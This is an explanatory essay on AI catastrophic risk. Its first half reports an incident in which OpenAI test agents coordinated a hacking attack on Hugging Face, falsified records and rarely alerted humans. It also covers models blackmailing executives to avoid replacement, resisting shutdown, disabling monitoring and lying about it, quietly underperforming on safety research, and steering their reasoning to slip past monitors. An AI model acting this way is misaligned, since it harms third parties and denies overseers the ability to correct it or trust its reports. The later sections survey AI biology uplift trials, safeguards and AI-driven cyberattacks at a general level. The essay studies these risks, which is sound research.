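OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the exercises. In a timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's engineers also described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn about the grader, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents.

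The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulative. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human.

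The argument between Yudkowsky and Hibbard about smiley faces left open whether a model that understood what people want would act on that understanding. At Hugging Face, understanding what people wanted mostly did not determine what was done.

The models' training helps to explain this behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems both increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. Training also taught models to work together through an official tool, and they went on to do so through channels of their own. The longer an agent could work on an exercise, the more likely it was to join the message board. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that rewarding agents for completing long tasks despite obstacles would produce this kind of persistence.

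The agents' behaviour fits instrumental convergence less neatly. They gathered credentials and computing resources, as the theory predicts, but some deliberately risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. One accepted what another agent called "permadeath". These sacrifices do not contradict the theory, because an agent that already expects to fail has little reason to keep running. But they do suggest that something other than a drive for self-preservation held the group together.

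OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, but its own chronology makes it look less rare. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, during unrelated training tasks such as finding a protein file. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run, and decided not to stop it. In early July agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and a new message board had appeared by the next day.

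The independent inquiry has limits too. OpenAI set its dates and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had falsified part of the record. The agents' reasoning suggests that they did this to fool the automated grader and rarely thought about deceiving people.

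### Acting against oversight

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions included a goal of promoting American industry. Emails then showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers added rules against endangering people or using personal information as leverage, Claude's rate fell to 37%.

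Lynch and colleagues admitted that they had given the models few other options and had put the incriminating facts close together, which may have made blackmail look like the obvious next step in a story. However, Claude used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. That counts against the idea that it was playing along with what it recognised as fiction, although what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour.

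Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. A model worked through maths problems and received a warning that the computer would shut down before it had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance vanished once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Palisade clarified its own instructions and still saw some resistance from o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Much of the original result therefore came from confusion about which instruction mattered more, so it is weak evidence that models want to survive.

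The record of later models is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its task during simulated security work. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which went through fewer tests. Astra's rate fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything not on its list was off limits.

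Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026) points out that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests and that Astra may have realised the targets were simulated. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. The two results are compatible because a model can behave better in everyday work and still go further out of bounds in a long hacking exercise.

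Real cases have also occurred outside hacking tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that in October 2026 two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring during routine software work, and that one falsely told the user it hadn't.

Keeping agents within their task is difficult partly because developers also want them to be persistent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent in scope and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) reports that the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying in scope or for telling users what it had done.

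### Worse work on safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra kept abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist when it helped with safety research. One project, on whether models sabotage their work, stalled for days and then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

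IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the rest of OpenAI's analysis. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded runs in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan.

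According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggested that Astra finds some of these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse them openly. That is plausible, because safety researchers often ask models to do things that look harmful, such as training another model to misbehave. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Soares took the result as a sign that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems and that developers should back off.

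Williams's explanation is less alarming than deliberate sabotage, but it still describes training that went wrong in roughly the way the accident argument predicts. OpenAI wanted a model that avoids harm, but the model it trained sometimes avoids work intended to prevent harm and doesn't always admit it. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that one of its automated graders sometimes favoured quiet underperformance over an open refusal, but it could not show that this was the cause.

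### How far does alignment training carry over?

The best evidence on the other side comes from training that improved behaviour in situations unlike those it covered. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic's Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

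OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had earlier reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, by training models against them. On 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. A few serious cases remained, including some in which the model considered the rules and acted covertly anyway. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

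These results make it hard to argue that alignment training only teaches a model to pass one test, but developers can't yet count on it to carry over to new situations. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement deserves some weight because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest in believing that its training works.

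It is also becoming harder to tell whether the training has worked. When instructed to change how it reasoned, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Financial Express. A model with that much control over its chain of thought could leave out what its monitors are looking for. OpenAI says that its evidence of this comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But OpenAI also admitted, Transformer reports, that "we would likely be unable to catch it" if Astra tried to underperform covertly.

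### Early signs or ordinary faults?

Sceptics have good reasons to discount some of this evidence. The blackmail scenario was contrived, and the human writing used to train models includes plenty of fiction about machines that turn on their owners, so the model may have been imitating those stories. The 96% figure is almost no guide to how often AI systems will blackmail executives in ordinary office use.

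These objections apply much less to the Hugging Face incident. Nobody designed that test to tempt the agents into attacking another company, and the servers were real. But OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, switched off safeguards and given many of them exercises they could not solve. Dubach argues that a whole system of tools, permissions and monitoring caused the incident, not only the model. OpenAI later found that the standard instructions and set-up in its products could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

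Better engineering would therefore have prevented most of the harm. That doesn't refute the accident argument, because Wiener and Bostrom both described machines that cause disasters without anything being broken. The agents could reach Hugging Face because their sandbox was leaky, but this doesn't explain why hundreds of them attacked it after recognising that doing so was outside their task. The rewards they had received in training help explain that.

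Members of the camp also doubt that fixing faults one by one will be enough. thezvi argues in another post that developers can learn from a failure if they use it to find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching the same failure leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's experience in July supports his argument. The company repaired the shared service, and within days the agents found another way to use it.

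The evidence is strongest for reward hacking, which turns up in training, experiments and everyday work. Models also break rules that stand between them and a goal, though they do so much less when the rules are explicit. There is little sign of the strange goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The agents' motives for cheating on a test and going along with the group are familiar, which supports Collier's view that misbehaving models have not looked alien.

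### What separates these cases from a catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report* lists ability, tendency and access as the three conditions for loss of control. The agents at Hugging Face had some of the tendency and, for a few days, some of the access. They could not keep going once people responded. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and they lost access to Hugging Face when the company revoked their credentials. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and encrypted it.

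The systems were also pursuing a small goal, passing a test, and nothing in the transcripts suggests a plan that extended beyond it. A system that threatened humanity would need a much longer-term goal and the means to obtain computers, money and human help while governments and companies tried to stop it. It would also need the ability to kill people on an enormous scale or permanently take power from them. No system has done anything close to that.

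The incident gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether other AI systems would protect people from a rogue one. Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI and used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI found that an AI reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But nearly all the agents that came across the attack while it was under way joined it, as Yudkowsky and Soares feared AI systems might. About 95% of them ran on the same model, so this is weaker evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

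Human control was not the main reason the attack faded, either. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not discover what its agents had been doing until a week later.

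## Does AI make biological attacks easier?

Terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible usually lack the ability, and the existential-risk camp fears that AI could supply it. Engineered disease is the camp's main example of AI making an older danger worse. A contagious pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) multiplies in each victim and travels with them, so a small group could do harm far beyond its own resources. It is much less certain that any pathogen could kill everyone.

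Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. No deliberate biological attack has killed on a comparable scale. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Very few people have both the skill to carry out such an attack and the desire to commit mass murder. Amodei argues that AI could remove this protection by letting a malicious but otherwise average person rent the intelligence of an expert.

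Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to carry out a biological attack and had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its biological programme still failed. In 1993 it sprayed a Tokyo neighbourhood with bacteria that turned out to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult did make a chemical weapon, but it bungled the release. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies threats to humanity's survival, told Transformer that the cult never worked out where and how to use the weapon. The attack it had originally planned could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

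People draw opposite lessons from this. Trained scientists with plenty of money failed, so perhaps such work depends on experience and organisation that no chatbot can provide. But a knowledgeable adviser might have caught a mistake like using a harmless strain.

An attacker must decide to attack, learn what to do, obtain materials, make the work succeed in a laboratory and release the result. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so AI matters most where a particular attacker would otherwise have failed. Researchers try to measure uplift, or how much better people do with AI than with their other tools, such as a web search. Nearly all their studies are about knowledge and laboratory skill. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, says researchers understand the operational side less well, and that is where Aum's chemical attack went wrong.

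### What the models know

The best-known measure of knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety and two universities. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to identify the likely cause. The designers chose problems that people can't solve by searching the web, including some that virologists normally learn about from more experienced colleagues.

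When the test came out in April 2025, TIME reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The experts' score understates their ability. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. They would surely do better in their own laboratories, with time to experiment. But the models answered questions in the same format, so their lead is real.

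Critics used to object that a chatbot only repeats what is already on the internet. Anthropic replies that the internet is full of contradictory advice and that a web page can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A good score on troubleshooting questions is evidence that models could give this kind of help, but does not show that a beginner could use the help.

### Novices at a computer

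Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave that help to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. "Dual-use" means usable for good or harm, and "in silico" means done on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each did longer coding tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

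Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly better than the experts. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other question sets that experts had taken.

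AI made no clear difference on one virology design task. The participants had all received the paper the task was based on, which suggests much of AI's value elsewhere lay in finding the right information. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were losing some of the benefit by ignoring good advice or asking poor questions.

These effects are large, but only ten people answered most of the written questions, some participants already had experience testing language models, and the study involved no laboratory work.

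### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use a language model.

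The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

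The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Those with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that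 pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

| What researchers measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test: experts, compared with recent models working alone | 22% | 55–61% |
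| Virology test: novices | 5% | 28% |
| All digital tasks: novices | about 5% | over 17% |
| Growing cells in a laboratory: novices | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks: novices | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial surprised most of the biologists and experienced forecasters who had predicted its outcome. On average, they had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Several lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. He also thinks people should not dismiss some novices' success in making a virus at all. However, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, so none of the nine who succeeded carried out a whole project.

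### Why the tests disagree

The virology test gives a model a clear description of a problem, written by an expert who knows which details matter. A novice in a lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge the model's answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Joe Torres, an author of the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

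Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, though a model might have spotted a problem from it. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, so heavier use would not have been enough.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, weakened a conclusion that had seemed obvious for several months, that the need for hands-on skill had protected the public from people using chatbots to attempt biological attacks. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, working for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with their laboratory notebooks.

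They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and then assemble them. Choosing them requires only a computer. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 12 produced the correct DNA. That 21% success rate seems to show that most of the 56 failed at the lab work, but the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had any chance of success, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

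The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so 41% may overstate how well everyone would have done with correct advice. Even so, the models often gave bad advice at a step where they should have been most useful, and manual skill could not have made up for it.

### What newer models change

An AI company can fix a model's wrong advice much more easily than a user's poor lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Active Site planned a follow-up for late 2026, but any such trial will lag behind the technology. Four leading models came out during the first trial. METR's essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check the results of the quicker tests.

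Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model helped them materially. This is weak evidence because the group was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

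Trained biologists may gain more than novices because they can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models wrote better plans for complex virology experiments, and wrote them much faster, than those who had only the internet. Every plan still contained an error that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas. In a separate exercise, one evaluator said Mythos had proposed steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

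That was the position in May 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described Fable 5, a newer model that outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company's assessments indicated that the model could give "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. The announcement does not include the results behind this judgement, but Anthropic acted on it by launching the model with almost all biology blocked, even though this annoyed many legitimate users.

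The laboratory trial can't show that today's models are safe, because it tested beginners using models that are now well over a year old. No published trial has measured how much current models help skilled biologists in the lab, and they would probably get furthest.

### Models that design biology

A chatbot mostly makes existing knowledge easier to use. Biological design models, a separate kind of AI, learn from data such as protein structures and DNA sequences, and can predict how a protein folds or propose a new one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the most famous, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Such models matter to the worst scenarios because they might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature, whereas a novice with a chatbot would be trying to copy an existing one.

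Biological AI tools are also hard to use. A journalist at Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. AI agents may lower this barrier by choosing and running the tools for people. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language models for RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could operate two of the tools, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data. Adding more biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. The models that companies keep on their own servers often refused.

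In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but none could design a new virus from scratch. The data needed to train such a tool did not exist. Later that year, researchers used genome language models, which are trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text, to design bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria). They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Some were different enough from known viruses to count as a new species, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*.

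This made part of the Academies' conclusion out of date within months, but designing these viruses is still far from designing one that could cause a human pandemic. The researchers started from a well-studied virus with a tiny genome, and they could quickly and safely test hundreds of designs on bacteria. A virus that infects people has to deal with human cells and an immune system, and researchers have no comparable way to test hundreds of versions or measure how well each would spread. The model's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, which is a sensible precaution, but others who train such models don't have to take it.

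General models have not made specialist tools obsolete. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a comparison in which broad DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and which mutations change it. Someone trying to design a pathogen would therefore probably need several tools and the expertise to combine them, at least until AI agents become more reliable.

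### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Tests of what people could do with AI don't show whether anyone is trying to do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not allege that any of the scientists meant harm.

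The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application presented the scientists as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. The requests came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then set it up to use other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

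In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company judges that these models helped mainly with clerical tasks and study design. Filters did not stop the third project, in which a reseller's customer had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application concerned the genes that help the smallpox family of viruses evade the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, mostly for apparently medical purposes, and the filters let most of that work through by design.

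Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of this is evidence of a planned attack, and Anthropic doesn't claim it is. The people involved were trained scientists with institutions behind them, whereas the scenario Amodei describes involves average people with a grudge. The closer precedent is Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If a scientist doesn't know what the work is for, an AI system is unlikely to detect its purpose from the scientist's messages. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's reading of these cases without the details it withheld, but the account does show that its filters stopped some of the work and only moved some of it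 elsewhere.

### Safeguards on the models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. The main safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also monitors conversations afterwards, controls who gets access, pays people who report weaknesses and guards the model's weights against theft.

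OpenAI told TIME in April 2025 that its safeguards had caught 98.7% of unsafe biological conversations in a thousand hours of testing. That is impressive, but a patient attacker can keep trying. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from about that time, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter people better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. However, such answers would also mislead legitimate scientists whom the model mistook for attackers.

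Stricter filters also cause problems. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic at first did this for some requests without telling users, and agreed to tell them only after a backlash. In August the company narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85%. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, the model that wrote the grant application in an hour. Anthropic wants to open its models' best biological abilities only to vetted researchers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for the same arrangement in 2025.

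A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Careful companies also can't make up for careless ones. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, complained to TIME that the most responsible developers spend time and money on safety while others don't have to. He wants governments to require an evaluation before each release.

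### Screening DNA orders

Other defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because these checks happen when an attacker tries to obtain the physical DNA, they could stop even someone who has had excellent advice.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders was long voluntary in the United States. A federal framework required it from April 2025, but only of companies that supply federally funded researchers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. In February 2026, two senators, one from each party, introduced a bill to make companies screen both customers and orders, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen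 sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN (2026) reported. The government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill and that Britain has said it will consider making screening compulsory.

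Screening works best on sequences that resemble known threats, and design models can produce ones that don't. In 2025 a team at Microsoft used AI to generate about 76,000 altered sequences of dangerous proteins, many of which got past the screening software then in use. The team worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the new versions caught most of the sequences that seemed likely to work. Nobody knows how many would have worked, because the researchers did not make any of them. They had been warned that doing so might look like developing a weapon.

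The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that governments must make screening compulsory and work on improving it. Even perfect screening would do little against a state that can make its own DNA.

### Detection and vaccines

AI can also help people detect and respond to outbreaks. Researchers at the University of Florida published an algorithm in 2025 that predicts which coronavirus variant is likely to spread fastest. The company Radical Numerics says it has a model that can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, which could be useful in a remote clinic or at a border. Inglesby expects AI to help develop vaccines and medicines faster and to improve clinical trials.

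A pathogen can spread while defenders are still responding to it. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after months of trials. AI that designs vaccines faster would have saved very little of that time. AI would help much more if it shortened testing and manufacturing, or detected the outbreak while there were still few enough cases to contain.

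## Which other deliberate uses of AI could be catastrophic?

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 other researchers from universities, non-profits and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early forecast of how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers crime, terrorism and repression, and considers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. The researchers expected AI to make attacks on computers, people and elections cheaper and to let less skilled people carry them out. The existential-risk camp goes further and fears that some of these uses could kill millions of people or put everyone permanently under the control of a few.

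Violent groups have begun to use chatbots, as the 2018 forecast suggested they would. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist insurgency, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. They told her that the group had consulted ChatGPT, Claude and other models about explosives, weapons and how to plan attacks. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that the group's factions set up special units to put fighters' questions to the models.

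Juelich calls this a "present and growing national security threat" in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. But she relied on defectors' accounts and had no records from AI companies, so she could establish only that former members thought AI had made them more effective. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, expects AI to improve what such groups already do more than to give them new kinds of weapons.

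The insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years, or about 2,000 a year. If AI made it ten times as deadly, the toll would be appalling but still far below the millions of deaths that count as a global catastrophe. To kill on that scale, a small group needs something that multiplies the effect of its efforts, such as a contagious pathogen.

### Cyberattacks on essential services

Software can also multiply an attacker's efforts, because copying a program costs almost nothing and thousands of organisations may run the same faulty system. Finding a way into each one used to require skilled people, but AI agents can now do much of that work.

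Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a noticeable rise in AI-driven attacks in late 2026. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, in several incidents since September attackers broke into organisations and disrupted their work with autonomous tools that security teams use to test their own defences. They exploited old, simple weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can find in minutes.

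On 5 December the FBI warned of similar campaigns, run with little human involvement, against infrastructure, government and law enforcement. They had been going on since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Hackers had recently got into an unclassified CIA system and a national police database. American officials increasingly suspect a group linked to China, though their agencies have not confirmed this publicly and China denies it.

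Researchers also record more software flaws every year. Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, but they can still gain more ways in as the total grows. Brundage and colleagues were right that AI would automate the search for flaws, but they looked only five years ahead, and the NCSC's warning came more than eight years after their forecast.

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one way in and doesn't mind breaking things, whereas a power company has to test a repair before installing it. But defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and they know their own networks. Britain's Project DROMOS, which uses advanced AI to look for flaws in government code, found hundreds of possible problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The NCSC warns of a widening gap between organisations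 that use AI to defend themselves and those with weak security.

If so, AI will favour whichever side is better organised, which is bad for essential services. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* points out that energy companies still run old systems not designed for the internet. Such systems are often hard to repair. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

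For an attack on the power supply to kill millions, most of a large country would probably have to go without power for weeks or months. Hospital generators would run out of fuel, pumps would stop delivering clean water and food would stop reaching the shops. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to roughly 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, many for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. To keep the power off for weeks or months, attackers would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or keep attacking faster than engineers could recover, across an area too large for its neighbours to help.

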